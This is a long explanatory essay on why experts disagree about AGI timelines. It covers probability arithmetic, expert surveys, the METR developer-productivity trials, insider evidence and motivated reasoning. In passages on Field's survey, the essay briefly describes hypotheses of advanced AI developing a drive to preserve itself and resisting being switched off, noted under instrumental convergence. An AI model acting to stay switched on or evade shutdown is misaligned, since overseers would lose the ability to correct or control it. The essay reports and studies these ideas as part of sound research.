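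All five thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can, would probably not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

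The two sides disagreed enormously about what would happen after those few years. On the *AI 2027* side, individual median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years.

The two sides disagree about where AI learns. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the superintelligence of *AI 2027*, which a company develops largely inside its own laboratory, with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that research and practical use advance each other. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarizes how depending on practical use would slow AI down. Developers have to wait for AI to fail in real conditions before they can learn from the failures, and customers may not want to be test subjects.

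Narayanan and Kapoor also define AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment. By that definition, no company could build it in a laboratory and then release it. Their definition, their view of how AI learns and their late date therefore support each other and are hard to dispute separately. In a section heading of their guide, they write that it is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another.

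The five had all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, AI had arguably done so by September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This doesn't undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's main thesis, which is about how fast organizations change.

### Small differences multiply

Suppose a rapid takeoff requires three steps, much as in Kokotajlo's argument. AI must automate AI research, this must greatly speed up progress, and the progress must remove AI's remaining weaknesses. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, ends with 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, while someone who gives each step 40% ends with about 6%.

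A smaller disagreement than that could produce the actual gap. Three steps at 80% each give roughly Kokotajlo's overall figure, and three at 53% each give 15%, the middle of Erdil's range. Neither has published probabilities for the separate steps, so this calculation shows only that moderate differences would be enough.

Moderate differences in probability are also hard to argue about. In 2023 Cotra gave Kokotajlo's scenario a 25% chance, and he gave it 50%. She called the difference one bit of evidence, meaning a factor of two, and pointed out that one bit is easy to find somewhere but hard to prove.

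Settling one step may not narrow the gap between two forecasts in percentage points. If AI research became fully automated, both forecasters would give the first step 100%. The one who gives each of the other two steps 80% would raise their overall forecast from 51% to 64%, and the one who gives them 53% each would go from 15% to 28%. They would still be 36 points apart.

A sceptic can also make almost anything look unlikely by breaking it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives too low an estimate if she forgets that success at one step often makes the next more likely, or that AI could reach the same result by another route.

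When dates depend on several factors multiplied together, disagreements tend to appear as ratios. On an Epoch AI podcast, Erdil recalled that his, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's timelines had been spaced about a factor of three apart in 2023. He found about the same ratio between his own timeline and his colleague Matthew Barnett's.

### Where the blame for a surprise goes

Bundled beliefs also slow convergence because a surprising result rarely shows which belief was wrong. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that AGI is far off and 60% sure that proving a famous theorem takes general intelligence. If an AI then proves such a theorem, at least one of her beliefs must be false. She was less sure of the one about theorems, so she will probably give that up and still think AGI is far off.

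If the two beliefs are independent, and the proof was equally likely in every case except the one it rules out, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence in the belief about theorems from 60% to 13%, but her confidence that AGI is far off only from 90% to 78%. She has reasoned correctly, though critics might accuse her of moving the goalposts.

Adjusting other beliefs slows her revision but doesn't stop it. A second surprise that contradicts another belief she held at 60% would lower her confidence from 78% to 59%, and a third would lower it to 37%. If she blames the other belief every time and stays at 90%, she is not updating as the probabilities require.

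People with short timelines can redirect surprises too. In 2025 Cotra wrote that she had expected AI assistants good enough to book flights and shop for her by then, but they hadn't appeared. She thought their absence was at least some evidence for longer timelines. The strength of that evidence depends on whether one expects good assistants to come well before superintelligence. Many people do, but Kokotajlo hardly does. He could point to a scenario he had published in 2021, in which useful assistants arrive only in 2026, a year or two before superintelligence as he then imagined it. Because he had recorded that belief beforehand, it is a better defence than one produced after the assistants failed to appear.

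### A survey of experts

Transcripts cover only a few people, chosen because they disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and about one in ten replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with nine common objections and claims about AI safety that Field took from interviews with researchers.

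Field found two groups of correlated beliefs. In the "controllable tool" worldview, future AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" worldview, advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, and researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. People with the tool view also wanted AGI sooner. Field uses "timeline" to mean the date people would prefer, not the date they expect.

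Two of his statements are closer to forecasts. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers agreed more than academics with the first statement (an average of 3.57, against 2.40) and much less with the second (1.86, against 3.18).

The worldviews are loose groupings, because Field linked any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25. For two yes-or-no questions that each split people evenly, a correlation of 0.25 means that 62.5% of people give matching answers, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison between professions is also fragile. It probably includes only seven safety researchers, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of these researchers were recruited from the fellowship programme that supported the study.

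Respondents also read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Their views barely changed, whichever passage they read. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews, but reading something for under five minutes is a weak test, and only 87 people remained by then, about 22 for each passage.

### Arguments on a podcast

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) studied reasons instead of ratings, using language models to extract the arguments about AI's risks and effects from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. An early version of the paper sorted premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. The September 2026 version separates forecasts from present facts and calls moral premises "evaluative".

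The models compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find premises that couldn't both be true. They also classified each conflict as a root or as one that would disappear if another were resolved.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
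| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |

(Definitional premises make up the rest.)

The guests talked a lot about facts but rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed more about how AI works and what will happen, which is roughly what the adversarial collaboration found too.

One comparison shows how a belief about the pace of AI progress can support other beliefs. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree about whether anyone can keep advanced AI under control. One root of that disagreement was whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. According to the models, settling that question would also resolve four other disagreements between the two men.

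The study is about risk, so it doesn't measure why people expect AGI at different dates. Its thousands of pairs come from only 193 conclusions, and most pairs match conclusions from people who never debated each other. The models also had to infer many premises that speakers left unsaid, including about two-fifths of the evaluative premises. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, which suggests the extraction was reliable but doesn't show that the later judgments of who disagreed with whom, and why, were reliable too.

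### Logic or loyalty

A critic could say that people adopt a bundle of beliefs because their friends hold it. Williams describes many people in AI safety and the effective altruist and rationalist communities as having "coalesced" around the superintelligence perspective. He accepts much of the direction it predicts but not the speed, so people can accept only part of a bundle.

Many of the beliefs in these bundles arguably support each other. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses. The first three are that AI will spread slowly, that its progress has speed limits, and that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible. The others are that people can control AI without solving alignment, that they can give speculative risks a low priority, and that they needn't prepare for distant ones. Anyone who accepted the first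 three would have good reason to accept the others, regardless of what their friends thought.

Cotra's record shows such a connection, because she revised two beliefs as someone would if they depended on each other. She had once thought that AI might need training on long tasks to become good at learning new things, but she later came to think that this ability mattered less. She also decided to forecast when AI could replace AI research engineers, because she expected very fast progress after that. She described the two changes as heavily entangled, since an AI that only has to speed up AI research has less need to cope with unfamiliar situations.

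Other pairings are harder to explain by logic alone. Kokotajlo and Erdil also disagree about how well future AIs will treat people, and how much it matters that current ones seem fairly nice. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence in 2027 and expect it to be kind, because the date doesn't show what AI will want. An early date is a reason for some extra pessimism, since it gives people less time to make AI safe.

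The statement in Field's survey that some AIs may deserve moral concern has little to do with whether AI is controllable, so it offers a rough check on whether loyalty alone holds the bundles together. If it did, we might expect this belief to correlate with the others. Field found that it hardly did, which counts against the tribal explanation. But his safety researchers agreed with the statement by about a point more than academics did, and seven people are too few to settle the matter.

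A correlation shows that people tend to hold two beliefs together, but not why. Field found that people who knew more about certain safety concepts were less likely to think the risks are overstated, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation for one such concept was only −0.23, and people who are already worried may read more about safety.

Combining professions in one sample can also create a correlation between beliefs. Field's safety researchers were far less likely than others to think the risks overstated or to believe that people can always turn AI off. Seven safety researchers in a sample of this size would produce a correlation of roughly 0.1 between those two beliefs, even if the beliefs were unrelated within every profession. That is too small to account for the links Field found, but this effect can make a correlation across a whole sample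 exaggerate how closely individuals connect their beliefs.

A better test would be to see how a person's other beliefs change when one of them does. If Kokotajlo became convinced that AI research can't speed up much without more chips, his forecast for AGI should move later. His opinion of how kindly a superintelligence would treat people should change much less, if at all. If people's opinions on both questions regularly changed together, loyalty or mood would be a more likely explanation than logic.

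## Using the models: experience that is hard to pass on

In debates, people give the reasons they can put into words. Many people who work with AI say they can't put their main reason into words, and that you have to use the models to understand how fast they are improving. They could mean several things by this.

Someone may have learned over months of daily use to sense what a model can do, much as an experienced nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it. Such knowledge is hard to share, even for someone who is willing, because they may be unable to explain how they know. Other kinds of experience are easier to share. Someone may have tried a better model or harder tasks than the listener has, and the listener can try them too. Someone who works at an AI company may have seen unreleased models or internal data, which the company could publish if it wanted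 to.

### Both sides appeal to experience

Enthusiasts often tell sceptics that they have used only weak or outdated models. Sceptics with technical jobs complain that enthusiasts don't use the models for real work. After Patel published his case for superintelligence by 2030, a reader called Jim asked whether he had "a real job where you use this stuff" every day, and guessed that he didn't. Jim had such a job, and said he was seeing nothing like what Patel described.

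Patel answered that he uses AI daily, though he called it debatable whether he has a real job. He also accepted much of what Jim implied. He put IT at 1% of the economy and well-specified coding at a small fraction of that, so most workers should expect to find AI disappointing. His forecast depends on AI becoming good at AI research, and people in most technical jobs can tell little from their work about whether that is happening.

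Jim's experience may therefore be accurate and still be about equally likely whether Patel is right or wrong. The same goes for an enthusiast who is amazed at how well AI handles her spreadsheets.

Much of Patel's own evidence comes from figures that AI companies have published. In his original essay, he cites OpenAI's report that the top 10% of its researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 over the summer of 2026. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Jim could read these figures, though he couldn't have learned them at work. The OpenAI figure shows how much its researchers used AI, not how much more they achieved.

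### The same model on different tasks

Two people can use the same model and reasonably form different impressions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks. Someone who mainly wants help with emails could try both and conclude that AI had stopped improving. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and do original academic research, and called it "jagged AGI".

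Using the models for demanding work can also leave a poor impression of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A person's experience of AI also depends on their place in an organization. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but the gains didn't fully carry through to the firms' software output. With AI agents, checking the code became a bottleneck, because reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. A programmer who says AI has transformed her work and a manager who sees a much smaller gain may both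 be right.

### A test of the impressions

Experienced users can also be wrong about how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial for METR, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When allowed AI, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

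| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by the developers | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed afterwards that AI had cut the time to 48 minutes. It had actually increased the time to about 71 minutes.

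The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, as their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Judging the effect of AI is harder because nobody does the same task both with and without it. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work.

Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, and Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. These findings weaken an objection enthusiasts could raise, that the developers didn't know how to use the tools.

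The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. The sample was small, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, both of which limited how much AI could help. Becker and colleagues thought more reliable models could speed up the same developers. Their finding that developers misjudged AI's effect by 39 percentage points is more relevant to timelines, although the error may be smaller or larger with newer tools.

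### Why the repeat failed

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it reported that AI had cut completion times by 18% for developers from the original study and by 4% for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9% (METR, 2026).

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken.

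The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks that would have best tested the enthusiasts' claims. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how much the speed-up had grown.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by letting everyone use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

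### What heavy users believe

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

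METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another of the seven did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work.

These answers are about productivity, so they can't show whether heavy users expect AGI sooner. One question did ask respondents to look ahead. The median respondent said AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected a multiple of 2.5 in March 2027. That is a rise of about 54% in the first year and 25% in the next, so the typical respondent didn't expect the gains to accelerate. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so other technical workers may see things differently.

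Even if heavy users gave earlier dates, using AI might not be the reason. People who already expect AGI soon have more reason to learn to use the models and to look for jobs at AI companies. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly give half of a group of light users several months of training and access to the best models, and ask everyone in the group for a full AGI timeline before and after. They could also ask new employees at AI companies for their timelines before they start work and again a year later, though by then the employees would have new colleagues as well as new information.

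### Insight that nobody can put into words

Peter van Inwagen was thinking of his disagreements with David Lewis, a philosopher he greatly admired, when he supposed that he had an insight he couldn't communicate. Van Inwagen believes that people can't have free will if the past and the laws of nature determine everything they do. Lewis disagreed, though he understood every argument van Inwagen could offer. The insight only had to be something van Inwagen couldn't express at the time, not something impossible to express.

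*Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that philosophers must have beliefs they can't communicate, because the beliefs they can communicate don't adequately explain why they disagree about many important questions. The same could be true of AI forecasters, who have mostly heard each other's reasons. But different priors or bias could also explain why they still disagree.

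Christensen's objection that a disagreement can't show which side has the insight also applies to AI. If one engineer senses that AGI is close and another senses that progress is about to stall, each can say that the other has no feel for the models.

Unlike the two philosophers, the engineers can test their claims. An art dealer who can't explain how she spots forgeries can still show her skill by picking them out. Similarly, someone with a feel for AI should be better than other people at predicting which tasks the next model will fail. Accurate predictions would be good evidence of insight into the models, but weaker evidence of insight into when AGI will arrive, for the same reason that accurate benchmark forecasts are.

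### What a listener can infer

The weight to give someone's amazement at a new model depends on how easily that person is amazed. Suppose a woman would be amazed 90% of the time if the model was a major advance and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Her amazement has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If a friend who is harder to impress would be amazed 30% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second, his amazement has a likelihood ratio of 10. Asking again once the novelty has worn off also helps.

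Social media makes such reactions harder to interpret because people who are impressed are more likely to post. Suppose 1,000 people try a model, and 20% of them will rave about it if it is a major advance, but only 5% if it isn't. About 50 or more enthusiastic posts will probably appear either way, so reading a dozen of them provides almost no evidence of a major advance. Asking ten users at random is much more informative. The chance that at least two of them will rave is 62% if the model is a major advance and 9% if it isn't, a ratio of about 7.

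Concrete reports deserve more trust than overall estimates. A programmer who says that AI rewrote a program overnight and that the new version passed every test is describing something she saw. To say that AI makes her three times as productive, she has to compare her work with what she would have done without it, a comparison that the developers in METR's study got wrong.

### Making private evidence public

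Outsiders can sometimes check insiders' claims using figures that companies publish. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this public figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

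Epoch AI analysed the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor made changes estimated to need more than 24 hours of work in total. The estimates may be wrong, but other researchers can repeat the analysis.

Companies won't publish everything, so outside evaluators sometimes examine confidential evidence and report their conclusions. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in the assessment of its research, but METR was free to disclose the redactions and say whether the findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

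Outsiders get much less access in other evaluations. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test Claude Opus 5.5 before its release and received no pay. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Evaluators can also judge how much weight insiders' impressions deserve. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how its staff use AI provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

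In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

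## Group membership and interest: what the data show

People inside AI companies have evidence that outsiders lack, but their salaries, shares and colleagues could also influence what they believe. Professors' careers and colleagues could influence their beliefs too. If these influences are strong, some of the disagreement over timelines comes from motivated reasoning, which is steered by what a person wants to be true or wants to be seen to believe.

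A testable version of this suspicion is that people's predicted dates for AGI follow their group, career or hopes more closely than their evidence can explain. If so, two forecasters with the same information and background beliefs should give different dates when one gains from an early AGI and the other from a late one. A difference between two professions isn't enough to show this, because professions also differ in what they know.

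### What each side has to gain

Companies can raise more money if investors think AGI is near. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes a startup founder who said that AI labs need another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations to get it. Early dates also help to recruit people who want to be there for the breakthrough and give AI safety researchers a sense of mission. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration pointed out that these researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right. The same reader thought the superforecasters had little to lose by raising their estimates of the risk to 2% or 3%.

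Predicting a late date for AGI can protect a researcher's reputation. A PhD student told Field and colleagues that academics who bring up runaway self-improvement in AI risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a researcher at a leading AI company thought academics also feared for their funding. Researchers who remember the "AI winters", when disappointed funders withdrew, have reason to dislike hype because they could lose their grants if AI disappoints again. A late date is also comforting to people whose skills AGI would make worthless.

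The same person can have motives to favor both an early and a late date. A safety researcher who dreads AGI would find a late date reassuring, but an early one would make her work urgent. A critic can therefore find a motive for whatever date she gives, so an accusation of bias is worth testing only if the critic says beforehand which way her motives should push her estimate.

### Comparing professions

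If career interests strongly affected forecasts, professions with different interests should give different forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the LEAP forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, two groups at a time. Of 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. They found no sign that economists were especially sceptical or industry staff especially enthusiastic.

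These comparisons could easily have missed modest differences. With about 75 people in each group, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is nearly half a standard deviation or larger. Only 20 of the 76 people in the industry group worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the result is weak evidence about staff at the leading companies.

Karger and colleagues also found small differences between groups. On average, superforecasters gave a 55% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, the public 59%, economists 61%, and AI industry and policy professionals 62%. Individuals within a group differed far more. The middle half of the AI professionals put the chance of the slow scenario anywhere from about 17% to 60%. By a rough calculation, whether someone was a superforecaster or an AI professional would account for less than 2% of the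 variation in their answers about that scenario.

The heads of AI companies do give unusually early dates. In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, OpenAI's Sam Altman expected AGI before the presidential term ends in January 2029, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis expected it in five to ten years. In spring 2026, the median forecast from LEAP's experts was still 2050. But company heads have the most money at stake and the best view of unreleased models, so bias and better information could explain the gap equally well. Their dates also span most of a decade, although all three run organizations that compete for money and staff.

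Interviews suggest that staff at leading AI companies may also differ from other researchers in what they expect. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, including seven from these companies and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a clear path to AI that could do AI research, while the academics were more divided and several expected major obstacles. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

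The sample was small and not random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The interviews don't necessarily conflict with LEAP, because they included the kind of people LEAP mostly lacks and covered self-improvement, where the two camps disagree most.

### Three explanations for one gap

Field and colleagues heard three explanations for why company researchers might expect faster progress. Working at a company may have changed their minds, people who already expected fast progress may have taken the jobs, or they may have learned something there that outsiders don't know. Staff said that their leaders encouraged discussion of self-improving AI, and sceptics added that companies answering to investors have reason to exaggerate. Some participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia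 for the labs. One former company researcher stressed the experience of watching progress overcome one objection after another.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in beliefs between researchers inside and outside AI companies, even if nobody changes their mind or learns anything new. Suppose 20% of 10,000 researchers expect AGI within ten years. If 10% of these believers join AI companies, but only 2% of the others do, believers will make up 56% of company researchers and 19% of those outside.

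People's views on timelines also affect whether they go into AI safety. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* noted that people who think AGI is very far away have less reason to become leaders in the field. In 2015, AI Impacts compared older surveys and found that researchers working specifically on AGI expected human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers did. People who thought AGI was centuries away would rarely have chosen to spend their careers on it.

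Personality may also affect who joins which side. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experiences. The Forecasting Research Institute regards these as ideas for further study.

People who leave a company offer a partial test, because they keep much of what they learned but lose the salary and daily contact with colleagues. Field et al. found mixed views among the four former company researchers they interviewed, while most current staff saw a clear path. We would expect this difference if financial interest or colleagues influenced people's views, but doubters may also be more likely to leave, and four people is a very small sample.

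Researchers could learn more by comparing employees of the same company. Its lawyers and salespeople may own the same shares and mix with the same colleagues as its technical staff, but they see less of the technical evidence. If their timelines shortened as much as those of the technical staff after joining, inside information would be a less likely explanation for the change, though non-technical staff can also hear about striking results quickly.

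### When peers change their minds

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why each side in the adversarial collaboration would learn so much from seeing its own peers change their minds. People may defer to their social or intellectual peers, or they may assume that people whose reasoning they trust would change their minds only because of surprising new information. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second reason is more likely but leave distinguishing the two to future work.

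A sceptic who learned that most of her fellow sceptics had become worried would have good reason to ask what had persuaded them. But if people in each camp wait for others in their own camp to change their minds first, evidence that would persuade both camps may spread slowly.

One way to detect a wish to fit in would be to randomly assign people to give their forecasts either privately or in front of their peers. Both groups would have the same evidence and know the same things about their peers' opinions. If the people answering in front of their peers gave dates closer to their own side's, they would be adjusting their answers to please those peers. The test would miss people who had sincerely adopted their friends' beliefs.

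### Unfamiliar arguments

Sceptics might also be less worried because they haven't come across the arguments. Field asked the experts in his 2025 survey how well they knew certain terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. He found that 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

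"Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Some of this gap comes from the few safety researchers in the survey, none of whom agreed. But even if all of them knew the term well, leaving them out would raise the 15% only to about 22%.

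Even so, familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated (Field found a correlation of −0.23). Field also found that the most worried experts knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so a sceptic could blame their worry on ignorance instead. All these answers concern danger, and a person could learn every term in the survey without learning anything about when AGI will arrive.

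### Hopes and identity

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested an old joke about futurists, that they predict the technology that will save them from death will arrive just in time for them to benefit. If that were true of AI, older forecasters would tend to give earlier dates. Armstrong and Sotala didn't find this pattern in a collection of past AI predictions. Their data are too old to describe today's forecasters, but the test is a good one because it links a specific motive to a pattern that can be checked in the dates.

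Field's more recent survey also shows a link between wishes and beliefs. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who never wanted AGI built gave it 1.8. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary reasoning, since someone who believes a misbehaving AI can always be turned off has less reason to delay AGI.

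Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers can change one thing at a time. The best-known are about politics. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans a table of made-up figures on whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime, and people were more likely to misread the table when the right answer went against their politics. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) models how such a person may reason. In this model, an unspoken loyalty shapes the reasoning from the start, so that the person ends up finding a "likely flaw".

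Kahan and colleagues also reported that people who were good with numbers were the most divided, which would be worrying for a field where many people have that skill. But Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large American sample. Kahan's design also can't fully separate the effect of party loyalty from that of prior belief. Someone who already had good evidence that gun control works would be right to check a table suggesting otherwise more carefully, whichever party she supported.

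Beliefs about AI can affect how people judge its work. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) found that people's ratings of how logical a text was depended mainly on their opinion of AI's reasoning, and much less on the writing style. People who thought AI reasoned badly tended to overrate human writing. An enthusiast and a sceptic who use the same model every day may therefore both find their opinion confirmed. But this effect comes from people's expectations, which may be unrelated to their group membership, and the raters weren't forecasting AGI.

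Researchers could borrow a method from political science to test whether group identity affects AGI timelines. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reviews research in which asking people to justify their party preference made them more likely to side with their party's leaders. Researchers could ask half of a group of forecasters to explain why they belong to their part of the AI world, and then ask everyone for a timeline. The question contains no evidence about AI, so if the forecasters who answered it gave different dates from the rest, identity would be the likely cause.

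### Dismissing a belief by its cause

Some critics reject a view altogether because of the incentives of the people who hold it. In her 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*, Jessica Taylor argued that social and financial pressures were distorting AI forecasts, especially towards early dates. Her examples included the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won more than a billion euros from the European Union but didn't produce the simulation. She also described how AI researchers had shunned the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus after he criticized their methods in 1965. Although her title calls it a scam, she thought most of the distortion was unconscious.

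Taylor's best argument is that nobody can judge the technical case in isolation, because what people read and which papers they trust depend on what others publish and praise. But she wrote that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for early AGI convincing. So her conclusion rested partly on a judgment about AI that the essay didn't defend.

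Readers replied that one could write a similar essay against almost any opinion. Long timelines were then the respectable view among AI researchers, several of whom worried that a burst bubble would hurt their funding. Six years later, one reader admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and wrote that the boosters of 2019 had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. Anyone who had ignored the boosters because of their motives would have been misled, though the boosters may still have been biased, since people can be right for bad reasons.

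Another version of the charge is that AI companies' claims are marketing. *The Economist*, in an article that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims were. Critics extend the charge to warnings, since saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound impressive. If marketing were the main source of the warnings, people in industry should be the most likely to repeat them. In Field's survey, they were slightly less worried than academics. They agreed more that catastrophic risks are overstated (an average of 3.57, against 3.27) and less that technical researchers should be concerned about them (3.71, against 3.95). But the survey included fewer than twenty people from industry, and ordinary engineers don't write a company's publicity. Academics also have an interest, because a frightening new technology makes their advice more valuable.

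An interest is a good reason to give someone's word less weight. Suppose a founder would predict AGI within five years 95% of the time if his private evidence pointed that way and 70% of the time if it didn't. His prediction then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. A prediction that AGI was far off would go against his interest and have a ratio of 6 in the other direction. The problem is worse when the evidence is secret, because listeners have only his word. As a partial remedy, one reader of Taylor's essay suggested that forecasters publish their full forecast and say how much of it rests on reasons they can't share.

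Judging an argument requires less trust in the speaker than taking their word, because a listener can check whether the conclusion follows. The slope of METR's graph is the same whether an investor or a professor points to it. Interest still affects which arguments people hear. If a company runs ten tests and publishes only the three most impressive results, readers have reason to look for the other seven, but the omission doesn't make the published results false.

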